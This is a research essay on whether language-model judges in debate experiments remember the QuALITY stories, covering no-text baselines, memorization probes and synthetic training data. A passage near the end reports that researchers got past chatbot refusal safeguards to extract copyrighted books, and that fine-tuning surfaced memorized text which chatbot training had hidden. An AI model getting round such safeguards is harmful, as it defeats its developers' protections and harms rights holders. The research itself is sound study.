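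Khan and colleagues gave the model no examples and did not name the story. They asked it to reason step by step and to choose an answer even if it was unsure, because declining to answer would score zero, below the half of questions that blind guessing gets right. For the full-text ceiling of 92.5%, they asked only for the answer, so the two baselines differ in reasoning as well as in access to the story.

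They also presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picks option A scores exactly 50%. Kenton and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues always put the right answer first in their single-order runs, so a model that always picked A would have scored 100%. Kenton and colleagues randomized the order and told the model so. They found that showing both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy, so randomizing is probably enough. With either method, a model that strongly favors one position will score close to 50% even if it leans slightly towards the right answers.

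### Scores since 2021

Microsoft's DeBERTaV3-large scored highest of the models Pang and colleagues tested without the story. They trained it first on RACE, a set of about 88,000 questions from school exams, and then on QuALITY's training questions. It answered 43.3% of the test questions correctly, and 38.2% of the HARD ones. With excerpts from the story it reached 55.4% on the full test, only 12.1 points more, and Pang and colleagues suspected that models of the time made poor use of the text. T5-base, trained only on QuALITY, seems to have made no use of it, since it scored 30.1% without the story and at most 29.3% with excerpts.

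Pang and colleagues also trained models on RACE alone, which helps show where the correct answers came from. Such a model has practised multiple-choice tests but has never seen a QuALITY question. With this training, DeBERTaV3-large scored 36.5% without the text. Adding QuALITY's 2,523 training questions raised that score by 6.8 points, but raised the best score with excerpts by only 2.4. On HARD questions without the text, the gain was 8.2 points, from 30.0% to 38.2%. All five models tested without the text showed a larger change on HARD questions than on the full set.

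The models could not have learned the test answers from the training questions, which are about different stories. They probably learned how QuALITY's writers tend to phrase right and wrong answers, or what tends to happen in old science fiction. Either would help a judge who cannot see the story, and the HARD filter evidently does not remove this advantage.

Pang and colleagues found that word overlap with the article does little to reveal the correct answer. Always choosing the option with the largest share of words that also appear in the article scored 26.6%, barely above chance. This method requires the article, so the result applies to readers who skim the text, not to judges who have no text.

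In Yang and colleagues' 2024 test, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% without the text, GPT-3.5 scored 44.8% and GPT-4 scored 51.3%. The annotators in Pang and colleagues' speed test, who had 45 seconds with the text, averaged 48.2% on a slightly different pool of questions. GPT-4 therefore did about as well without the text as people did after a quick look at it.

With the full text, GPT-3.5 scored 72.6% and GPT-4 scored 86.1%. Because these scores were roughly 30 points higher than without the text, Yang and colleagues concluded that the texts were obscure enough. This was reasonable for their experiment, which needed a model with plenty left to learn. Debate experiments need, more strictly, a judge that starts at chance, and GPT-4 scored 26 points above chance without the text.

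Kenton and colleagues also ran a no-text baseline in 2024, using four judge models and 128 of the 400 questions in Khan and colleagues' set. They published the QuALITY scores only as a chart. On their three hidden-text tasks combined, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with a debate than in the no-text baseline.

Little evidence exists for newer models. Researchers now often use QuALITY without the text to test ways of adding documents to a model's knowledge, usually with small models. *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025) uses Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 8B. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tests whether small sets of added parameters can store the contents of documents, including QuALITY's development-set texts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same 39.49% for Llama 3 8B that Yang and colleagues reported two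 years earlier.

Debate researchers also still use the dataset. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) states that a judge who sees only the transcript must decide based on the quality of the arguments. That is true only if the judge could not have answered without the arguments.

No leading model of 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published no-text score on QuALITY. Today's best models would probably score higher than GPT-4's 51.3%, since the score rose with each stronger model that Yang and colleagues tested. Copies of the dataset have also had more time to enter the training data of newer models.

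### What the correction for guessing measures

The usual correction for guessing converts accuracy into *k*, the share of answers that a model would have to know if it guessed blindly on the rest. With four options and an accuracy of *a*,

*k* = (*a* − 0.25)/0.75.

For DeBERTaV3-large, *k* is (0.433 − 0.25)/0.75, or 24%. For GPT-4 it is (0.513 − 0.25)/0.75, or 35%. For questions with two options, both 0.25 and 0.75 become 0.5.

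| Model and preparation | Options | No text | Corrected (*k*) | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-large, trained on RACE | 4 | 36.5% | 15% | 53.0% (excerpts) |
| DeBERTaV3-large, trained on RACE and QuALITY | 4 | 43.3% | 24% | 55.4% (excerpts) |
| Llama 3 8B, title and author given | 4 | 39.5% | 19% | 60.4% (excerpts) |
| GPT-3.5, title and author given | 4 | 44.8% | 26% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4, title and author given | 4 | 51.3% | 35% | 86.1% |
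| Khan and colleagues' judge, story not named | 2 | 48% | −4% | 92.5% |

A model that remembers nothing but can rule out two implausible options scores 50%, which the formula converts to a *k* of 33%. GPT-4's 35% is therefore not necessarily the share of answers it remembered. DeBERTaV3-large, a much smaller model, is unlikely to remember the plots of forgotten magazine stories, yet when trained only on RACE it scored 11.5 points above chance, compared with GPT-4's 26.3. The comparison is rough because the two models answered different QuALITY questions, but it suggests that a large part of GPT-4's margin over chance doesn't require memory.

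The error can also go the other way. If tempting wrong answers make a model's guesses worse than blind ones, it must remember more than *k* to reach a given score. So *k* is just the score on a different scale, which is why it can be negative, and is neither an upper nor a lower limit on memory.

*NovelQA* (2024), a test on books of more than 200,000 tokens, allows a rough check because models answered its questions in two formats. Without the books, GPT-4 picked the right option 60.9% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 picked it 51.8% of the time. When they had to write their own answers, they scored 34.3% and 22.4%. The multiple-choice scores correspond to *k* values of 48% and 36%, each about 13 points higher than the written score. Strict marking of written answers could explain some of that gap, but the options also help a model that partly remembers a book, or that remembers none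 of it but can rule out implausible answers.

The novels' fame probably explains why GPT-4 did so well without them. With the whole novel in the prompt, it scored 71% in the original experiment and 67.8% when *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) repeated the run. Having the book raised its score by only 7 to 10 points, compared with 35 on QuALITY. GPT-4's trouble with such long texts may explain some of this difference, but questions about QuALITY's short, little-known stories do seem to depend much more on having the text.

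### Why 51% with four options fits 48% with two

If GPT-4 could answer 35% of the questions correctly without guessing and chose at random on the rest, it would score 67.5% with two options per question, almost 20 points above Khan and colleagues' figure.

Nonfiction could account for some of the gap, because a model may know a lot about the subject of a magazine article. Yang and colleagues used 265 texts and 4,609 questions, which match the totals for QuALITY's training and development sets combined. About 23% of those questions concern nonfiction, which Khan and colleagues excluded. But even if GPT-4 had answered every nonfiction question correctly, it would have needed 37% on the fiction to reach 51.3% overall. If it instead did as well on nonfiction without the text as it did on the whole dataset with the text, it scored 41% on the fiction, still far above the 25% expected from guessing.

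The HARD filter probably accounts for more of it. All of Khan and colleagues' questions are HARD, compared with half of Yang and colleagues'. Khan and colleagues also dropped questions that annotators rated as needing very little of the text. DeBERTaV3-large trained only on RACE shows the filter's effect most clearly, because it had not learned any habits of QuALITY's writers. It scored 30.0% on HARD questions, which implies about 43% on the others. If GPT-4 had the same 13-point gap, its score on HARD fiction would be about 6 points lower than its score on all the fiction, or between 35% and 45%. The correction for guessing converts that range to 57% to 63% with two options.

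The one remaining wrong option is the best distractor, but that conversion still assumes it is no more tempting than the two that were dropped. A model that could rule out those two anyway gains nothing from their removal and still scores 50%. Scores of 51% and 48% are therefore close to what a model with no memory of the stories could produce. To measure this effect, someone would have to give one model the same questions with the best distractor and then with a random one. Kenton and colleagues paired right answers with random wrong ones for other datasets, but they kept Khan and colleagues' pairs for QuALITY.

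The 48% is also imprecise, because it comes from only 47 questions. Its standard error is between 5 and 7 points, depending on how often the model changed its answer when the options swapped places. A true score of 57% would be well within the margin of error, and even 63% would not be far outside it. Khan and colleagues also ran their baselines on the larger set of 400 questions and saw a clear trend with the strength of the judge model. If that trend holds for the no-text baseline, stronger judges either guess better or have memorized more.

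Differences in prompting probably matter less. Kenton and colleagues found that giving judges worked examples did not significantly improve their accuracy, and that step-by-step reasoning either made no significant difference or lowered it. Most of those judges were reading debates, though, so the results may not fully apply to a judge who sees only a question.

Naming the story could help a model more if it remembers the story. One question in QuALITY asks what the tone is like throughout the story. Without a title, a model that had memorized every story in the dataset could not tell which one the question was about. Other questions contain an unusual character name that might identify the story. Titles can also help a model guess, especially for nonfiction, where they often reveal the subject.

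Khan and colleagues' baseline can miss a judge's memory of a story because it uses only the bare questions. During a debate, the judge reads character names, plot details and word-for-word quotes, any of which could remind the judge of a story it did not recognize from the question alone. A judge could thus score 50% on the bare questions and still answer from memory once the debate starts. Giving the judge the title and author is a better way to check for memory, even though the debate might not reveal them.

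### How memory and misleading guesses could cancel out

A score near 50% might also combine real memory with guesses that are worse than chance. This is an inference from how researchers selected the questions, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

In the speed test, annotators who failed to find the answer in time presumably chose whichever option seemed most plausible. Most of them therefore missed the questions where that option was wrong, and those were the questions that became HARD.

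A made-up example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose the obvious answer is right for half of the questions and wrong for the other half, and hurried annotators get 70% of the first half right but only 20% of the second. Then 16% of the first half and 94% of the second become HARD. Questions whose obvious answer is wrong therefore make up 85% of the HARD subset, compared with half of the original pool. The example implies an average speed-test accuracy of 45% and a HARD share of 55%, fairly close to the actual 48.2% and 49.9%, although many other combinations would fit as well.

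Choosing the best distractor then makes the judge likely to see the tempting wrong answer. Suppose a judge remembers a fraction *m* of the answers and guesses on the rest, and only 40% of its guesses on the resulting two-option questions are right. Its accuracy is *m* + 0.4(1 − *m*), which is 48% when *m* is 13% and 50% when *m* is 17%. A judge that remembers one answer in six would therefore score about the same as one that guesses at random.

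Some evidence suggests that the guesses would not be this bad. People who almost certainly had no memory of the stories scored about 60% on questions that Khan and colleagues filtered in the same way. DeBERTaV3-large scored above chance on HARD questions even when Pang and colleagues trained it only on RACE. The filter seems to have weakened the plausibility prior without reversing it, at least on average. For memory and guesses to cancel out, the judge model's guesses would have to be clearly worse than people's.

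The judge probably scored 48% because its guesses were weak and a bare question could trigger little memory. But the result can't rule out a substantial amount of memory. Even if the judge guessed blindly whenever it did not remember, a true score of about 62%, the upper end of the margin of error, would mean it remembered 24% of the answers.

Filtering with models instead of people creates a similar problem. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark built from full-length novels, removed every question that any of several models answered correctly without the book. The highest score without the book on the remaining questions was 11.7%. This filter removes questions that the models answered from memory, but it also removes those they guessed correctly and keeps those they guessed wrong. The low score is therefore partly a result of the selection. Testing a model that took no part in the filtering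 would be fairer.

### Removing the question as well

A no-text run still includes the question, so it cannot separate clues in the wording of the options from everything else. Some researchers have removed more of the test to isolate those clues. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues studied a task in which a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. A simple classifier given only the second sentence was right about 67% of the time on one widely used dataset, where chance is about 33%.

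Kaushik and Lipton applied the same idea to reading tests in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018). They found that models given the passage but no question could score above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories. In *Artifacts or Abduction?* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave language models only the answer options. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

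None of the QuALITY runs described above removed the question. One of Pang and colleagues' examples suggests why removing it would be worth trying. The question asks how many caves two characters had traveled through before their crash, and the options are thirty seven, forty seven, thirty and forty. Knowing about life or science fiction doesn't help to answer it. But writers often make wrong answers by altering the right one, and "thirty seven" and "forty seven" each share a word with two other options, while "thirty" and "forty" each share a word with only one. A judge who notices this could narrow the choice to two without reading the question.

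If GPT-4 scored close to 51% on QuALITY from the options alone, most of its advantage would probably not depend on remembering the stories. Even then, the wording of the options might not be what gives away the answer, because a model can sometimes infer the missing question from the options, as Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger also found. If the score fell to 25%, the advantage would depend on the question, but the result would not show whether GPT-4 used the question to recall the story or to pick the most plausible answer.

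## Probes for memorized story text

A more direct way to check whether a model has memorized a story is to test it on the story's text instead of asking questions about the story. Researchers have developed several such probes, mostly because of concerns about copyright, privacy and contaminated benchmarks. The probes differ in how much access to the model they need.

| Probe | What the tester does | What counts as a hit | Does it work through a chat interface? |
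|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Supplies the opening of a passage | The model gives the exact next tokens a high probability, or writes them out | Only the version that has the model write, and chatbots may refuse |
| Name-filling | Hides a character's name in a short passage | The model supplies the name | Yes |
| Surprising words | Hides words that are hard to guess from context | The model supplies at least two of them | Yes |
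| Membership inference | Computes a score for the text, usually from the model's token probabilities | The score passes a threshold | Usually not |

These probes all look for traces of a story's wording, and none tests whether a model that can recite the story also answers questions about it correctly.

### Continuing a passage

The standard continuation probe takes 100 consecutive tokens from a text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each passage gets a yes or no result.

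Greedy decoding, which always takes the model's top-ranked token, can miss text that a model has memorized. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, a model with published training data. The model got the first 36 tokens right but ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding picked the wrong token and then drifted away from the text. When the researchers sampled from the model's likelier tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly.

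They therefore measure the probability of the whole continuation. If the continuation consists of tokens *s*₁ to *s*₅₀, its probability *q* is

*q* = P(*s*₁ | opening) × P(*s*₂ | opening, *s*₁) × … × P(*s*₅₀ | opening, *s*₁, …, *s*₄₉).

Software can compute this in one pass without generating any text, but it needs the model's token probabilities. The product shrinks quickly, so even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, *q* is only about 0.5%.

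*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applies this measure to whole books. The researchers counted a passage as a hit if *q* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They started a new 100-token window every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated how much of the book the successful continuations covered. They tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that developers used to train several of the models.

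Most of the books had less than 2% coverage, even in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized more than any other model tested. However, that model's coverage of the first Harry Potter book was about 96%, and it was still 43% with a much stricter threshold of 50%. When the researchers prompted the model with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a short program to keep it writing, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

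Llama 3.1 70B could continue about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, yet it had memorized almost all of *1984*. A low average for a collection of stories therefore would not rule out that a judge has memorized some of them.

Coverage also depends on the length of the opening. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5% with 50-token openings to nearly 80% with 800-token openings, so a probe with short openings can badly understate what a model has stored. Quotes in a debate might similarly help a judge remember the story, although scattered quotes are probably weaker reminders than 800 consecutive tokens.

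### How many attempts a given probability implies

A probability is easier to interpret as a number of attempts. If one attempt reproduces the text with probability *q*, it fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the text at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a desired probability *p* and solving for *n* gives

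*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*),

rounded up to a whole number. For *q* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.5, *n* is 69. The average wait for the first success is longer, 1/*q* or 100 attempts, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

A passage at the 0.1% threshold needs 693 attempts for an even chance of appearing, and 2,995 for a 95% chance. The Pythia passage needs only four for an even chance, although greedy decoding would never produce it. A tester who has only a chat interface and tries each passage once or twice will miss a lot of text that the full probability calculation would find.

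### What an unseen text would score

A hit is evidence of memory only if the model would be unlikely to produce the same words without having seen them. The 2025 book study checked this with novels published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. In one of them, no continuation outside the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, far below the 0.1% threshold. The researchers also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could continue only well-known quotations that it had probably seen elsewhere, including a Bible passage and part of a speech by Barack Obama. A few hits in a story may also come from quotations or publishing boilerplate.

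Short matches are much less reliable evidence of memorization than long ones. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages from before and after the training cutoff of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the older passages for ten tokens, but it also did so for 1.84% of the newer ones. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% was a single passage that overlapped with the training data.

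They also paired books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. They counted a passage from the old book as memorized only if it scored higher than every passage in the new book, after removing quotations from older sources. For Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, so the usual 0.1% threshold is extremely conservative. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book had a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least likely memorized passages would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, too many to run in practice.

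A model can therefore hold information about a text even if nobody could get it to recite that text in practice. If a judge fails to recite a story, that is weak evidence that it has no memory of the story.

The comparison is difficult for old stories. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, where no unseen story exists to compare with because Arthur Conan Doyle will not write another. They suggest comparing with other unseen mysteries or with English prose in general, and stating that the match is looser. The same problem affects 1950s magazine fiction whose authors have died.

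### Famous and forgotten books on Project Gutenberg

The materials in *Memorization* are closer to those of the debate experiments because all 32 books came from Project Gutenberg. The researchers sorted the books by number of ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, and by whether Gutenberg had released them before Llama 3's training cutoff in December 2023 (27 books) or after it (five books).

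They gave the model 500 tokens at a time and compared the next 30 tokens it wrote with the real ones. Their main measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two passages share divided by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0 to 1, and partial matches count.

The researchers first tested nine of the books on Llama 3.1 70B before Meta had trained it to behave as a chatbot. Five had median scores above 0.4, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* scored a perfect 1. The other four scored below 0.2. Two of those four were released after the cutoff. The remaining two, *Rosin the Beau* and *Science and Medieval Thought*, were on Gutenberg before it but had a total of two Goodreads ratings. The researchers could not tell whether the model had trained on these two books and retained little, or had never seen them.

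In a larger test, the researchers used the chatbot version of the model, which they had fine-tuned to recite. Across the 32 books, the correlation between similarity and Goodreads ratings was 0.5. *The Communist Manifesto* scored highest, at 0.95, followed by *Alice* at 0.91 and *Romeo and Juliet* at 0.76. This is probably because famous books have more copies online.

However, a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. The sample also had few books with a middling number of ratings. Of the 27 earlier releases, 14 had at least about 100,000 ratings and eight had fewer than about 100. Goodreads ratings are also an imperfect guide to the number of copies online. *The First Book of Adam and Eve* had only 344 ratings but was among the five books that scored above 0.4, perhaps because religious websites also carry the text.

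Similarity scores can also rise without any memory. When the researchers had the models write at length from the opening of each book, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 scored higher than the other two models on the two unseen books. They suggest that chatbot training may bring out newer data. A simpler explanation is that any fluent prose in a similar style scores higher on word overlap. If so, a low but nonzero score for an obscure story would be very weak evidence that the model had memorized it.

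### Filling in a missing name

Name-filling needs only the model's answer. In *Speak, Memory*, the researchers drew 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one character's name but no other names of people or places. They replaced the name with a blank, told the model that the passage was in its training data, and required a one-word guess. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have been right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got none right.

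GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book and 57% of those from *1984*. It averaged 24.4% on novels published before 1923, but 3.3% on bestsellers and 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, showed a similar pattern, with lower rates.

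Science fiction and fantasy had the highest average of any genre, 23.5% for GPT-4. The sample consisted of novels and included *Dune*, *Fahrenheit 451* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, so the average is weak evidence about memorization in experiments that use little-read science fiction stories from magazines.

To test whether GPT-4 was more accurate on famous books, the researchers searched Google for ten-word phrases from each book. The correlation between accuracy and the number of results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books, which is still well above what chance would produce. They suspect that popularity explains both the accuracy and the number of results. *OWL* (2025), which also uses name-filling, similarly reports high accuracy on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* but almost none on less prominent works.

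A correct name is weaker evidence of memorization than 50 correct tokens, because a model may favor certain names regardless of the passage. When GPT-4 and ChatGPT guessed wrong, they were more likely to give names from books they had memorized well than from other books. This bias could produce some correct guesses in famous books, though it could hardly explain a score of 98%. A tester can detect lucky guesses by changing the character's name throughout the passages and counting how often the model still gives the original name.

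Short stories also supply few passages to test. The researchers excluded any book with fewer than 100 suitable passages. An average QuALITY text is long enough for only about 100 passages of 50 tokens, and many of those would be unsuitable because they contain no name or more than one. Testers would have to pool results across stories, which would show whether a model remembers some of the stories but would not reliably identify which ones.

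### Hiding other surprising words

Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, extended name-filling to any word that is hard to guess from its context. They measured each word's surprisal, −log P(word | context), with BERT, a small older model that is less likely to have memorized the text. They then hid the most surprising words one at a time and asked the tested model to fill each gap. Because the probabilities come from BERT, the tested model can be closed. One of their passages calls somebody "basically a hexagon", and "hexagon" is a good word to hide because almost nobody would guess it.

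They counted a passage as memorized if the model recovered at least two such words. Their test set, from BookMIA, was about half passages from popular books, which GPT-4 was presumed to have memorized, and half passages from books published in 2023, after the tested models' cutoffs. With character names as the hidden words, the probe flagged 75.3% of the popular-book passages, and 82.2% of all the passages it flagged came from popular books. With other surprising words, it flagged only 62% to 64% of the popular-book passages, but these still made up about 82% of the passages it flagged. When they instead asked GPT-4 to continue the passages, only 56.8% of the flagged passages came from popular books, compared with about 50% for flagging at random.

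The 82.2% would not carry over to a collection of obscure stories. The published figures imply that the name version wrongly flagged about 16% of the unseen passages. Suppose a model had memorized 50 of the 1,000 passages in a collection and the probe's error rates stayed the same. The probe would flag about 38 of the memorized passages and about 154 of the other 950, so only about one in five flagged passages would be memorized.

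The test also compared older, popular books with books from 2023, so some of the difference may come from GPT-4 being better at filling gaps in one kind of prose, whether or not it remembers the passages.

### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference tries to establish whether a text was in a model's training data at all, which is a broader question than whether the model can recite it. The simplest method averages the model's surprise over the whole text:

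loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(token | preceding tokens).

A low loss suggests that the text was in the model's training data, but predictable text also has a low loss. Newer methods therefore compare the loss with that of another model, or score only the least likely tokens, which should be even less likely in an unseen text. Testers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

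Several membership methods have scored well on books, with one reaching an AUC of 0.88 for GPT-3 on BookMIA. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) showed that such results may have little to do with memory. A simple classifier trained on the word counts of each passage, without a language model, reached 0.937 on BookMIA. Its most useful words included "upon" and fragments of contractions such as "didn't", which partly reflect changes in formatting. The classifier was distinguishing old books from new ones, and a membership method may do the same.

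Their critique covers an earlier study of Gutenberg books by some of the same researchers. That study tried to prevent the problem by using only books first published between 1850 and 1910. The training texts were books that Gutenberg released before February 2019, and the unseen texts were books it released later. The word-count classifier still reached 0.889 after the researchers removed the first and last tenth of each book, where Gutenberg puts its standard notices. The later releases had less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs.

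Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found an even simpler clue when they rebuilt the Gutenberg test. Gutenberg had changed the ending of its web links from ".htm" to ".html". Using such details from the first 1,000 characters, they identified 55.1% of the training books while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. The best published membership inference method had identified 18.8% at the same error rate. They still identified 16.6% from the text of the books alone.

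Random selection removes this problem because it makes the training and held-out texts alike in date and style. Meeus and colleagues tried nine membership methods on a Pythia model with randomly held-out texts, and none did significantly better than chance. Randomly held-out web text often overlaps with the training data, which makes the task harder, but the researchers had already excluded the texts that overlapped most. The methods may work better on larger models or on texts that appear many times in the training data. Still, the high scores on books are not good evidence that the methods work.

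A few methods use a model's writing instead of its token probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) tests one of them on closed OpenAI models. The paper acknowledges that its data may suffer from the difference in dates, but uses it because closed models leave few alternatives.

Comparing QuALITY's stories with science fiction from 2026 would be an extreme version of this problem, since English has changed over the seventy years between them. Magazine stories from the 1950s that Gutenberg releases after a model's cutoff would be a better comparison, but the Gutenberg experiments show that even books from the same decades can differ in their formatting. The newly released stories might also have been online elsewhere before the cutoff.

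### When a chatbot does not recite

Asking a model to continue a passage works best on models that just extend the text they receive. Developers train chatbots to reply to the user instead, and often to avoid reciting copyrighted text, so a chatbot may fail this probe even when it has memorized the passage.

The Gutenberg experiment shows directly that chatbot training hid Llama 3.1's memory of some books without erasing it. The version without chatbot training could continue five of the nine books tested, while the chatbot version scored close to noise on all nine. The researchers then fine-tuned the chatbot version on 500 passages from 43 other Gutenberg books, with an instruction to recall texts from its training data. Scores recovered noticeably for the five books, with *Alice* returning to about 90% similarity, but stayed low for the other four. The fine-tuning passages came from different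 books, so they could not have taught the model the recovered text.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 and submitted 100 articles that GPT-4 had allegedly reproduced. Ravichander and colleagues found that by May 2024 the model no longer reproduced them exactly, probably because of further training or filters on its output. Their surprising-word probe still did better than chance at telling these articles from CNN articles published after the cutoff, and up to 70% of the articles it flagged came from the *Times*.

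*Extracting books from production language models* showed, with models from 2025, that direct extraction from commercial chatbots can still work. The researchers gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied directly and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got around their safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% and stopped at the end of the first chapter.

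That 4.0% doesn't measure how much GPT-4.1 remembers, because the researchers recovered more text when they started again from later chapters, and the model sometimes complied with the same prompt it had earlier refused. Across all four models, most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. None of the models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel, or of a novel published after their training cutoffs. A tester with only a chat interface can get the same result from a book that a model has barely memorized, one that it declines to recite and one that it has never seen.

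Fine-tuning could in principle bring out more memorized text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. The experimenters gave the models detailed summaries of each excerpt, about half as long as the excerpt, and collected 100 attempts at each. They counted any run of five matching words from any attempt as a recovered part of the book, so even a common phrase such as "two cups on the table" would qualify. They removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a summary can still steer a model towards the original wording without containing it.

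The most serious objection is that they did not run the same test on unseen books. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% comes from memory. Cooper accepts that some of the models' longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of hidden memorization. The dispute is about how much the models memorized, and the evidence concerns published books, not obscure magazine stories.

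### The QuALITY stories remain untested

Nobody seems to have published a continuation, name-filling, surprising-word or membership probe of the QuALITY stories. The closest evidence comes from no-text baselines, whose scores mix memory with guessing. The belief that models do not remember these stories therefore rests on their general tendency to recite famous texts more than obscure ones. That tendency makes it unlikely that a model could recite most of the stories, but it doesn't rule out exceptions.

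Running a continuation probe on open-weight models would take little computing. At one window every ten characters, an average story from the debate experiments needs roughly 2,800 windows. All of QuALITY's Gutenberg stories together would need about as many as 29 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, while the 2025 book study ran more than 3,000 book-length tests. Testers would first need to remove Gutenberg's notices, which a model may have memorized. They could not do this the way *Memorization* did, by dropping the first 2,000 and last 5,000 tokens of every book, because that would leave nothing of an average QuALITY story.

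Most closed models would need name-filling or surprising-word probes instead. If a probe clearly succeeded on the hidden story but failed on comparable unseen stories, that would be strong evidence that the judge's memory includes the story. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model may remember a plot without reproducing the text. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it reproduced no passage long enough to count, but it still had the young knight Ser Waymar face the inhuman Others alone in the snow and die, as he does in the novel.

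## What a model learns from a story in its training data

Outsiders cannot know whether a particular story was in the training data of a closed model, or of most models with downloadable weights, according to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). Some researchers get around this by adding texts they choose to a model's training and measuring how its answers change.

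### Training on the stories themselves

Yang and colleagues checked that the QuALITY texts were obscure enough, then tried to teach 265 of them (1.3 million tokens in total) to Llama 3 8B. Before any extra training, the model scored 39.49% on questions about the texts without seeing them.

The obvious approach was to continue the model's original training, next-token prediction, on the texts. The researchers varied the number of passes through the texts and the share of ordinary web text mixed in, which helps preserve what the model has already learned. Four passes with about a tenth ordinary text worked best on a validation set. Even so, the model ended up below 39.49%.

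They suggest two reasons. The texts cover a narrower range of English than the original training data, so training heavily on them may have damaged the model's general ability. Each text also presents its facts in very few ways, and models generalize poorly from that. In the "reversal curse", for example, a model trained on "the only survivor was Dr. Venn" may be unable to say who Dr. Venn was.

These explanations have different implications for a leak. If the problem was too little variety, the model learned little that it could use. But if training damaged its general ability, it might have learned some of the plots and still scored lower because it had become worse at answering test questions. Llama 3 8B may have seen some of these stories in its original training, in which case the 39.49% already includes the effect of whatever it learned then.

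### Training on discussion of the stories

The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo write about each text, using a method they call EntiGraph. GPT-4 Turbo first listed the important people, places and concepts in the text. It then received the text again with two or three items from the list and explained how they were related. The researchers did this for every pair and for some groups of three. A list of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 items from a single story yield 435 passages from pairs alone.

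For the invented story about Dr. Venn, the list might include Venn and the rescue crew. A passage relating the two would probably explain that she refuses to board because the crew's breath does not fog. The story might never say this in one sentence, since the breath and the refusal could be in different scenes. Many of QuALITY's questions are "why" questions, so some of the generated passages probably come close to stating an answer.

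The result was 455 million tokens of discussion, or 1.7 million per text, about 350 times the length of the originals. After two passes through it, Llama 3 8B scored 56.22%. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. Accuracy rose much more slowly with paraphrases of the stories, of which the researchers generated 38 million tokens using three fixed prompts.

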